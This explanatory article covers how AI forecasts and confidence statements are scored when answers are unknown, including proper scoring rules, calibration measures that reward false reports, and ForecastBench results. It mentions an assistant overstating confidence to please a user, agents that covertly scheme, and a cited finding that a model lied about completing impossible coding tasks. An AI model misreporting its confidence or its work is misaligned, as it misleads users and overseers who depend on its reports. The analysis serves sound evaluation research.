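# Scoring AI confidence on questions that lack ground truth

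## What does it mean to score confidence when the answer is unknown?

Scoring confidence means grading a stated probability numerically, normally by comparing it with what turned out to be true. Meteorologists developed the best-known method for scoring rain forecasts, where the answer arrives within hours. AI research assistants now state their confidence in claims where the answer may be years away or may never come. The usual scoring methods can't be applied to these claims until there is a known correct answer, which researchers call the ground truth.

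Suppose a user works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and has a training method that seems to keep today's models honest. An AI assistant says there is a 70% chance that the method will still work on much stronger models. Nobody can check this today. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, where the risk is low and people can still judge the result, and that the methods may not carry over to stronger ones.

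Such numbers could still affect important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the safety research on their own successors. That research ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent.

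### Probability as a report of confidence

The 70% is a degree of confidence that the method will work on much stronger models. It isn't a frequency that anyone could observe by repeating the case, because the method will either work on those models or fail. A bet helps explain what the number means. Someone who is 70% confident, and who doesn't mind risk at small stakes, would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the method works. Two people with different evidence can hold different numbers without either having made a mistake.

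A stated probability is therefore a report about the person or system that states it, as well as a claim about the world. The user who hears "70%" might worry that the assistant's estimate is poor. She might also worry that 70% isn't the assistant's estimate at all, and that it has a lower one and is being encouraging. (For an AI system, the number it "holds" is shorthand for the estimate that its own processing supports, whatever number it then writes down.)

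### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had the second worry about weather forecasters. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they thought.

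The Brier score, as now usually defined for yes-or-no claims, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The scorer averages this over all the questions, and lower is better. An assistant that gives a method a 70% chance of working scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the method works and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the method works and 1.20 if it fails.

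Now suppose the assistant really does hold 70% and is choosing which number q to state. By its own lights the method works with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.3, so the Brier score it should expect is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

which multiplies out to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21. The first term is zero only when q is 0.7. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty itself, and no choice of q will remove it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the same sum with the sign reversed, so that higher is better, and draws the moral that it does not make sense to lie.

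| Stated probability | Brier score if the method works | Brier score if it fails | Expected Brier score, for someone who holds 70% | Expected logarithmic score, for someone who holds 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | infinite |

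Exaggerating to 90% improves the assistant's score if the method works. But the assistant estimates a 30% chance that it will fail, and the extra penalty in that case outweighs the gain on average.

A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

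Other scoring rules look just as sensible but don't encourage honest reporting. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100% instead, she expects only 0.30, so the rule rewards her for claiming certainty she doesn't have. Accuracy, which counts how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, has a milder defect. Someone who believes 70% gets the same score for saying 51%, 70% or 99%, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that several papers on AI forecasting report accuracy among their measures, and they advise never using it as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

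The two strictly proper rules differ in how they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. The Brier score of a single yes-or-no claim can't exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no upper limit. If an assistant puts the method's chance of working at exactly zero and the method works, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in its comparison of four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but their average logarithmic score is infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin. The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted in the paper, thought it unacceptable to treat one mistaken zero as an unforgivable sin. Others may think a research assistant deserves that penalty for wrongly calling something impossible.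 Both rules make 70% the best report for someone who is 70% confident, so the choice between them depends on how severely to punish extreme mistakes.

### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence should be true. If it gives 70% confidence to 200 claims about alignment methods, it is calibrated at that level if 140 are true and overconfident if only 90 are.

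Calibration is therefore a property of a set of claims, and can't be judged from the single claim about the user's method. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain under 20%, and only half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, but the high forecasts were much too high, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale.

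Scoring calibration directly instead of using the Brier score can bring back the problem that Brier set out to solve. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, on a finite sample, earlier calibration measures can all reward a forecaster for stating a probability she doesn't believe. A doctor whose employer judges her by such a measure has a reason to misstate a patient's risk of cancer so that her record looks better calibrated. Hartline and colleagues construct a measure without this flaw. They also note that squared error can't serve as a calibration measure, because it doesn't shrink to zero for a calibrated forecaster. An assistant that says 70% about claims that prove true 70% of the time still averages 0.21. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative, meaning that her stated probabilities may do little to separate claims that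 prove true from claims that prove false.

### Three ways the truth can be missing

Every score so far needs a 1 or a 0 in its formula. In alignment research, that value can be missing for quite different reasons.

Sometimes the answer is unknown now but will be known later. Suppose a laboratory plans to run an existing honesty test on its next model, and the assistant gives a 70% chance that the model will pass. Once the laboratory has trained the model and run the test, the claim is settled, provided that the laboratory defined a pass in advance. Researchers can also create this situation artificially. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff, so that the answer exists but the model hasn't seen it.

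Other questions have answers that are too risky to obtain. One example is whether an advanced model would take harmful actions if it had a real opportunity. The direct test is to give it that opportunity and watch, but Bowkis and colleagues rule this out because the experiment could itself cause serious harm. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as behavioural tests, probes of the model's internals and trials on weaker models, and then have to judge how informative that evidence is.

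The hardest questions to score are those that nobody has an agreed way of settling. For example, researchers sometimes build a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted fault, to study that fault, and it is unclear how relevant an experiment on such a model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer, with fuzzy tasks like this one, where reasonable experts may disagree and human judgement may be systematically flawed. An assistant can still say that the experiment is "70% likely to be relevant", but neither waiting nor a larger budget will settle that claim, because experts have not agreed on what observation would count as the answer.

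The user's question could be any of the three kinds, depending on what "work" means, and the assistant's "70%" does not show which meaning applies. If it means passing a named test on a named future model, the answer won't be known until that model is tested. If it means that the stronger model never does serious harm when it has the chance, testing it directly would be too dangerous. If it means that the model has truly taken on the goals its developers intended, there may be no agreed way to tell.

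### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities come to what happened, and the Brier score is the usual measure of it. A report is honest if the stated probability matches the one the assistant holds, even if that probability is a poor estimate. The distinction comes from weather forecasting. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) separated consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, from quality, the match between the forecast and the weather.

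An assistant can be honest and still be wrong. If it is 70% confident that a method will work and says so, but the method fails, its Brier score is 0.49. It can also be honest and badly calibrated, for example if it is 70% confident in each of a class of claims, and says so, but only 40% of them prove true.

An assistant can also be right while stating a probability it doesn't hold. Suppose it holds a 40% probability that a method works but says 90%, because the user has spent two years on the method and plainly hopes for good news. If the method works, the assistant gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is better than the 0.36 an honest report would have received. Over many such claims, exaggeration will worsen its average score if the probabilities it holds are well calibrated, but they may not be. Suppose that claims to which an assistant inwardly gives 50% prove true 70% of the time, and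 its developer adds a correction so that it says "70%" whenever it holds 50%. Its stated numbers on those claims are now calibrated, and its average Brier score on them drops from 0.25 to 0.21. Few people would call this lying, yet none of those reports is honest in the sense defined above.

A good score can't certify that a forecaster is honest, because the formula includes the stated probability and the outcome but not the probability the forecaster actually believes. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) analysed 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in detail. They could not assess consistency, meaning whether the forecasts matched the forecasters' judgements, because they had no access to those judgements. They added that this is typically the case.

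A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their true confidence, but *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the classical rules implicitly assume a forecaster who maximises expected score. Developers may have trained an assistant to pursue something else. Bowkis and colleagues observe that training on human feedback pushes AI-generated research towards what looks correct to human judges, and they cite an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

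### What can stand in for the answer

When the ground truth is missing, the scorer needs a substitute answer key to check claims against. Even rain forecasters use one. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which maintains a public guide to checking forecasts, notes that the "truth" in forecasting comes from rain gauges, satellites and other observations, and that people mostly ignore the errors in these sources. That is reasonable when the errors are small compared with those in the forecasts.

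Errors in the answer key start to matter when the key is less reliable, because a proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting her probability that the key will mark a claim true, which may differ from her probability that the claim is true. Suppose the key gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. A forecaster who is 70% confident in a claim should expect the key to mark it true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so her best report is 66%. If she is 99% confident, her best report is about 89%. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about the logarithmic score, where errors in the key can reward forecasters for moving extreme probabilities towards 50%.

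There are four main substitutes for a known answer. The scorer can wait for an event that settles the claim, such as a method passing or failing a test whose terms were fixed beforehand. The scorer can ask a panel of experts at a later date and use whatever they agree on. The scorer can base each respondent's score on what other respondents report, an idea that *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) applies to the reviewing of scientific papers. Finally, the scorer can test whether the assistant's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, an assistant that gives a method a 70% chance of working and a 45% chance of failing has contradicted itself, because the two should add up to 100%.

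## Can an assistant be well calibrated and still say nothing useful?

It can, and it takes no skill. Suppose a user asks an assistant about 100 proposed alignment methods, each time for the chance that the method will pass its test, and half of them pass. An assistant that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims to which it gave 50% proved true. It has also told the user nothing about which methods to try. (It would even pass a simple consistency check, since 50% for a claim and 50% for its negation add up to 100%.)

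Now suppose the assistant can tell promising methods from poor ones. It gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 45 prove true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 prove true. This assistant is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone can't distinguish it from the one that always says 50%. But its Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with 0.25.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts that show where a good or bad score comes from. He called them reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Plainer names are miscalibration, informativeness and base-rate uncertainty.

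To derive the split, take all the claims to which an assistant gives the same probability p, and let f be the fraction of them that prove true. Each true claim costs (1 − p)² and each false one costs p², so the group's average Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The term (p − f)² is the group's miscalibration. The term f(1 − f) is the score that would remain if the assistant corrected its stated probability from p to f.

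Next, average over all the groups, counting each in proportion to its number of claims, and let b be the base rate, the share of all the claims that prove true. The average of f is b, so the average of f² is b² plus the average of (f − b)². The leftover f(1 − f) therefore averages b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)², which gives

Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

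or miscalibration, minus informativeness, plus base-rate uncertainty. Informativeness is large when the assistant's groups differ a lot from one another in how often their claims prove true. The assistant has no influence over b(1 − b), which depends only on the set of claims.

| What the assistant says about 100 claims, half of them true | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
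|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10%, for groups that are 90% and 10% true | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 99% and 1%, for the same two groups | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 10% and 90%, for the same two groups, the wrong way round | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 75% and 25%, for groups that are 100% and 0% true | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The assistant that says 99% and 1% is miscalibrated, but its score of 0.098 is far better than the 0.25 of the perfectly calibrated assistant that always says 50%. The last row adapts an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022). That assistant separates true claims from false ones perfectly but gives probabilities too close to 50%, and it still scores better than the calibrated assistant that says 90% and 10%. Informativeness isn't enough by itself either, because an assistant that gets its two groups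 the wrong way round is exactly as informative as one that gets them right.

The tiny penalty for saying 99% can mislead, though. Among the claims that this assistant calls 99% likely, one in ten fails, where the user would expect one in a hundred. That factor of ten adds only 0.008 to the Brier score, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who deploys a model because it is "99% likely" to be safe. The logarithmic score penalizes the overconfidence more heavily. It is 0.47 for saying 99% and 1%, compared with 0.33 for saying 90% and 10% and 0.69 for always saying 50%. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits in a similar way, and that a forecaster who is better informed, in a precise sense, does better on the informativeness part.

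Miscalibration is also the easier fault to correct. A user who has seen the record can read "99%" as "90%" from then on. No similar correction helps with 100 answers of 50%, because they don't distinguish one claim from another. Foster and Hart prove that the correction works even while the record is still building up. If a scorer replaces each forecast with the fraction of earlier claims given the same forecast that came true, then in the long run the Brier score falls by the full amount of the miscalibration, whatever the sequence of events. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

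### How calibration error can reward a false report

Researchers nonetheless widely use calibration errors to compare and tune models (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*). The usual one is the expected calibration error. For each probability p that a forecaster states, it takes the gap between p and the fraction f of those claims that are true, then averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of claims.

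Hartline and colleagues give an example in which this measure scores a truthful forecaster worse than one who always says 50%. Each claim has its own true probability, drawn evenly from the range between 1/3 and 2/3, and the truthful forecaster knows and states it exactly. No two claims get the same number, so each forms its own group, in which f can only be 0 or 1. If she gives a claim 58% and it proves true, the gap is 0.42. Every gap is at least 1/3, so her calibration error is too, however many claims she answers. The forecaster who always says 50% has all her claims in a single group, where the chance errors mostly cancel, so her calibration error shrinks towards zero as the claims accumulate. With 100 claims, her expected error is about 0.04, compared with about 0.48 for the truthful forecaster.

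The Brier score ranks the two correctly, with 0.241 for the truthful forecaster and 0.250 for the other. The difference is small because the claims' true probabilities are close to 50%. Under the expected calibration error, even a forecaster who always says 51%, which is slightly wrong, beats the truthful one. Hartline and colleagues also prove that, under the calibration measures in use before theirs, a forecaster who replaces all her numbers with their average never gets a worse score, whatever the outcomes.

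In practice, researchers group nearby probabilities into bins, such as 50% to 60%, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues calculate that a truthful forecaster's chance error still grows with the square root of the number of bins she uses, so a forecaster who puts all her claims into one bin keeps an advantage. The choice of bins can also change the ranking. When they compared image classifiers, switching from 2,000 bins to 5 reversed the relationship between the usual calibration error and the quality of the predictions.

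A forecaster who learns each answer before the next question arrives has another way to cheat. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with events in blocks of three: a coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen, and one that certainly will. A truthful forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks the coin will rarely come up heads exactly 50 times, so her calibration will usually be slightly off. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the toss. If it lands heads, she then says 50% for the event she knows won't happen, and if it lands tails, for the event she knows will. Each block therefore adds one true claim and one false claim to her record at 50%, which makes her calibration perfect. But in every block she states a probability she knows is wrong, and this doubles her Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

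Haghtalab and colleagues found this fault in nearly all the main calibration measures. Under the expected calibration error and several smoother alternatives, there are cases where a strategic forecaster gets no penalty while a truthful one's total penalty keeps growing with the number of claims. Scores based on proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, were the exception, but they don't measure calibration alone. The researchers propose computing a smooth calibration error on a random selection of the claims and averaging over all possible selections. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so she gains much less by cancelling them. A truthful forecaster's expected penalty is then within a constant factor of the lowest anyone could achieve, so lying could still lower it somewhat.

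### What the 2025 repair costs

Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive to lie completely, under narrower conditions. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works in four steps:

1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and divide the claims into those with a stated probability below it and those at or above it.
2. In each of the two bins, add up the stated probabilities, subtract the number of claims that proved true, and square the result.
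3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the total number of claims.
4. Average over all possible thresholds.

Unlike ordinary squared binned error, this calculation doesn't divide by the number of claims in a bin. That division favors large bins, which gives forecasters a reason to lump claims together. Without it, a truthful forecaster's expected squared error in a bin is the sum of p(1 − p) over the claims in it. These sums add up to the same total however the claims are divided, so she gains nothing by moving claims between bins.

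One drawback is that the reward for knowledge becomes very small. In the example of 100 claims with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the truthful forecaster expects a score of 0.00241 and the one who always says 50% expects 0.00250. The truthful forecaster's advantage of 0.00009 is far smaller than the changes of about 0.0035 that luck alone causes in the other forecaster's score from one set of 100 claims to the next. Any calibrated forecaster's expected score is her expected Brier score divided by the number of claims, so an informative forecaster's advantage over a vague one shrinks as the claims accumulate. This is unavoidable if every calibrated forecaster's score is to reach zero.

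The proof also requires the outcomes to be independent of one another, and claims about alignment are often true or false together. Suppose 100 claims all depend on one shared assumption that has a 50% chance of being right, so they are either all true or all false. A truthful forecaster says 50% each time and gets 0.25 on the new measure. If she instead says 25% for an arbitrary half of the claims and 75% for the rest, her expected score improves to 0.20, so the measure rewards her for inventing differences between the claims. Her expected Brier score would get worse, from 0.25 to 0.31, because the Brier score is computed for each claim separately and stays proper however the claims are related.

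Finally, the forecaster must make all her forecasts before she sees any answers. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when answers arrive one at a time, no measure can both reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones and always make truthful forecasting the best strategy. In their simplest example, a run of fair coin tosses is followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. Very occasionally, every toss comes up tails. A truthful forecaster will then have given heads a 50% chance each time without it ever coming up, and she can make her record look perfect by continuing to say 50% for the certain events.

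With 20 tosses, that would happen about once in a million attempts, which suggests the theorem may matter little in practice. Gokul and colleagues then construct measures under which a truthful forecaster's expected penalty is almost the lowest possible, and the gap closes very quickly as the number of claims grows. They do this partly by adding a small multiple of the Brier score.

Truthfulness also conflicts with protecting the people who act on forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) examine a measure of how much worse off a decision-maker could be for trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate. They find that it gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty, and they prove that no measure can be truthful if it always limits this loss and gives low penalties to accurate forecasts. The conflict largely disappears if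 small random disturbances affect the true probabilities.

### Passing a calibration test with no knowledge

Someone who always says 50% is calibrated only if half the claims are true. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can become calibrated on any sequence of events.

Forecasting can be described as a game against an imagined opponent, called Nature, who chooses the events. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can always defeat her, for example by making it rain whenever her forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If she chooses her forecasts partly at random, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

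A simple version of the method, of a kind that Foster and Hart call forecast-hedging, shows how a forecaster can be well calibrated without reading the questions. Suppose she uses only multiples of 10%. Among the claims she gave 40%, 10 more proved true than she forecast, and among the claims she gave 50%, 10 fewer did. For the next claim she tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If the claim proves true, either her error at 40% grows by 0.6 of a claim or her error at 50% shrinks by 0.5, depending on the coin. If it proves false, either her error at 40% shrinks by 0.4 or her error at 50% grows by 0.5. In both cases her total error grows by 0.05 of a claim on average, and a finer scale makes the increase smaller. When the two errors are unequal, she weights the coin to balance them. She can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring values, or one value with no error, because claims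 given 0% can't prove true less often than forecast and claims given 100% can't prove true more often.

The theorem has three requirements. First, the forecaster must be able to randomize, and whoever chooses the event must not see the result beforehand. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual assumption as an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws. Second, the forecaster must make many claims. In the bound that Haghtalab and colleagues attribute to Foster and Vohra, average error falls with the cube root of the number of claims, so 1,000 claims guarantee an error on the order of 0.1, and a million claims 0.01. Third, the forecaster must learn each answer before she makes the next forecast. An assistant that makes claims nobody can settle never learns the answers, so it can't use the method, but nobody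 can test its calibration either.

A more demanding test than calibration wouldn't expose the ignorant forecaster either, if the test has a fixed length and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost always pass it. The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved this in 2003 by treating forecasting as a game against Nature. If the ignorant forecaster knew the probabilities by which Nature was choosing events, she could state them and pass. The minimax theorem then implies that she has a single random strategy that does about as well whatever Nature chooses. To use it, she has to know in advance how the test works, and the test has to accept the true probabilities whatever they are.

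In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided the verdict at any time depends only on the events and forecasts up to then. They also showed that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't pass. Such tests have to use forecasts conditional on events nobody has yet observed when the test rejects the forecaster. Few human forecasters would agree to fill in a whole tree of conditional forecasts. An AI assistant might, although the tree doubles in size with every additional yes-or-no question.

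These theorems prove that such strategies exist, not that any real assistant uses one. But they do show that a good calibration score is weak evidence of knowledge when the forecaster has had feedback and a reason to look good. The theorems assume that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass the test, so they don't apply to a test that requires a low Brier score, which she can fail. On fair coin tosses, for example, she can't expect a score better than 0.25. Such a test therefore gives an honest forecaster no credit on a subject where nothing can be predicted.

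### GPT-4 and the always-50% forecaster

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading language model, did not forecast clearly better than answering 50% to every question. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered it in a three-month tournament with 843 participants on the forecasting site Metaculus. For each of the tournament's 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon, they compared GPT-4's single forecast with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

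GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, and the human crowd's was 0.07. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The crowd did significantly better than that, but GPT-4 did not (p = 0.23). Schoenegger and Park wondered whether training on human feedback had pushed GPT-4's forecasts towards the middle of the scale. Its forecasts were somewhat less spread out than the crowd's, but the difference was not significant.

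With only 23 questions, this result doesn't show that GPT-4 knew nothing. Its score was better than 0.25, and the spread of its scores gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.28, so it could be either a useful forecaster or a useless one. The evidence for a gap between GPT-4 and the crowd is much stronger (p = 0.003).

In a larger but less careful test from the same year, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight gave GPT-4 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold (*Are language models good at making predictions?*, 2023). The model was overconfident, as events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. dynomight then split each subject's Brier score as Murphy did. GPT-4 had scored better on politics than on science, and the split suggested that this wasn't only because the science questions were harder. The blogger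 couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the answers in training. Both tests are now out of date, and *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) has since tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions.

### Rewarding informativeness

Statisticians often advise forecasters to be as informative as they can while staying calibrated. A scorer can apply this advice by checking calibration first and then ranking the forecasters who pass by informativeness. The assistant that says 90% and 10% then scores 0.16, and the one that always says 50% scores zero. Lu and colleagues prove that, under a truthful calibration error, a more informative calibrated forecaster never has a larger expected error than a less informative one. But a scorer who applied the rule strictly would disqualify the assistant that sorts every claim correctly and says 75% and 25%, because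 it is miscalibrated. It makes more sense to correct the stated probabilities first and then compare the assistants.

Another remedy is to measure skill against the base rate. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the assistant's Brier score to that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does only as well as the base-rate forecaster scores zero. In the table above, always saying 50% scores zero, saying 90% and 10% scores 0.64, and saying 99% and 1% scores 0.61.

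The comparison matters most when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose only 10 of the 100 alignment methods work. An assistant that says 10% every time has zero skill, but it gets a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the assistant that sorted the methods well when half of them worked. A reader who sees a Brier score of 0.09 without the base rate therefore can't tell whether the assistant has any skill.

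The scorer should take the base rate from earlier claims if she can, because calculating it from the claims she is scoring makes the skill score improper on small samples. For research claims, it may be unclear which earlier claims to use. To estimate how often alignment methods work on the next model, she could use the success rate of all published methods or only of those that worked on the previous model, and an assistant may show skill against one base rate and none against the other.

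### Why both remedies need an answer key

Informativeness and skill depend on f and b, the shares of claims that prove true, which can't be calculated from the stated probabilities. Suppose an assistant gives 90% to 50 claims and 10% to 50 others. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second are true, its Brier score is 0.09. If 25 in each group are true, its informativeness is zero and its Brier score is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. The assistant's answers are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the answers alone can tell the cases apart.

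The spread of the stated probabilities equals their informativeness if the assistant is calibrated. The scorer doesn't know whether it is, so the spread is not a reliable substitute for measuring informativeness. For example, an assistant that said 99% or 1% at random would have a wide spread but a Brier score of about 0.49 on claims of which half are true.

With an imperfect answer key, the calculation is still possible but the results are distorted. Suppose again that the key mislabels one claim in ten at random. The good assistant's 90% claims, of which 90% are true, will now appear to be true only 82% of the time, and its 10% claims will appear to be true 18% of the time. Its measured informativeness falls from 0.16 to 0.10, its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.15, and it looks overconfident although it isn't. The assistant that always says 50% still gets 0.25 and still looks perfectly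 calibrated. Errors in the key therefore narrow the measured gap between an informative assistant and an uninformative one, and if the key is wrong half the time, the uninformative assistant gets the better Brier score.

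## How are AI forecasts scored when events settle them later?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to wait for the event and use its outcome as the answer. A scorer writes a question that nobody can answer yet, sets the rules for settling it, collects forecasts before a deadline, and calculates the Brier or logarithmic score once the outcome is known. An assistant's 70% forecast that a laboratory's next model will pass an existing honesty test could be scored this way. Most of the evidence so far comes from politics, economics and other news, where many questions settle and forecasts rarely affect the results, though a forecast about research sometimes can.

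### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuing public test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, calls it the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models can't have learned the answers in training, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

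In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus reconstructed the scoring from the benchmark's public code and data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from sites where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Entrants give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. They can also see the market price from ten days before the deadline.

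A new system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts. By then enough of its questions have settled to give a fairly stable ranking, although only about 70% of systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there. A preliminary leaderboard lists systems after about ten days, but it uses only dataset questions.

Entrants from different rounds answer different questions, and a score of 0.10 on hard questions may show more skill than 0.08 on easy ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline. Suppose that price was 70% and an entrant said 80%. If the event happens, the entrant scores 0.04 and the market 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.49, and the adjusted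 score is +0.15. Lower is still better, and zero means the entrant did as well as the market price.

This adjustment keeps the incentive to be honest, because the entrant has no influence over the market's score. For someone who holds probability p, states q and faces a price of m, the expected adjusted score is

(q − p)² − (m − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. At best, then, she expects to beat the market by the square of her disagreement with it. Someone who correctly holds 80% when the price is 70% gains only 0.01 per question, so even a real advantage takes a long time to show.

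Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Finally, it adds back a constant for the average difficulty and converts the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √score). Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

The comparison includes much less human data than AI data. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench questions once, on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since settled. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so comparing them with the superforecasters depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty.

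### From a clear gap to likely parity

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that at the start of 2026 superforecasters still led the two best AI entries, one from Elon Musk's company xAI and one from the startup Cassi, by 0.017 Brier points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. At that rate, the remaining gap would close in about a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

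In March, four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Three of them fell back within weeks as more questions settled, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. In April, the superforecasters also had a wide lead on market questions, with a Brier Index of 80.3 compared with 75.8 for the best AI system.

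In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Several systems on the main leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's system had overtaken them on market questions. The institute had tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, and the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

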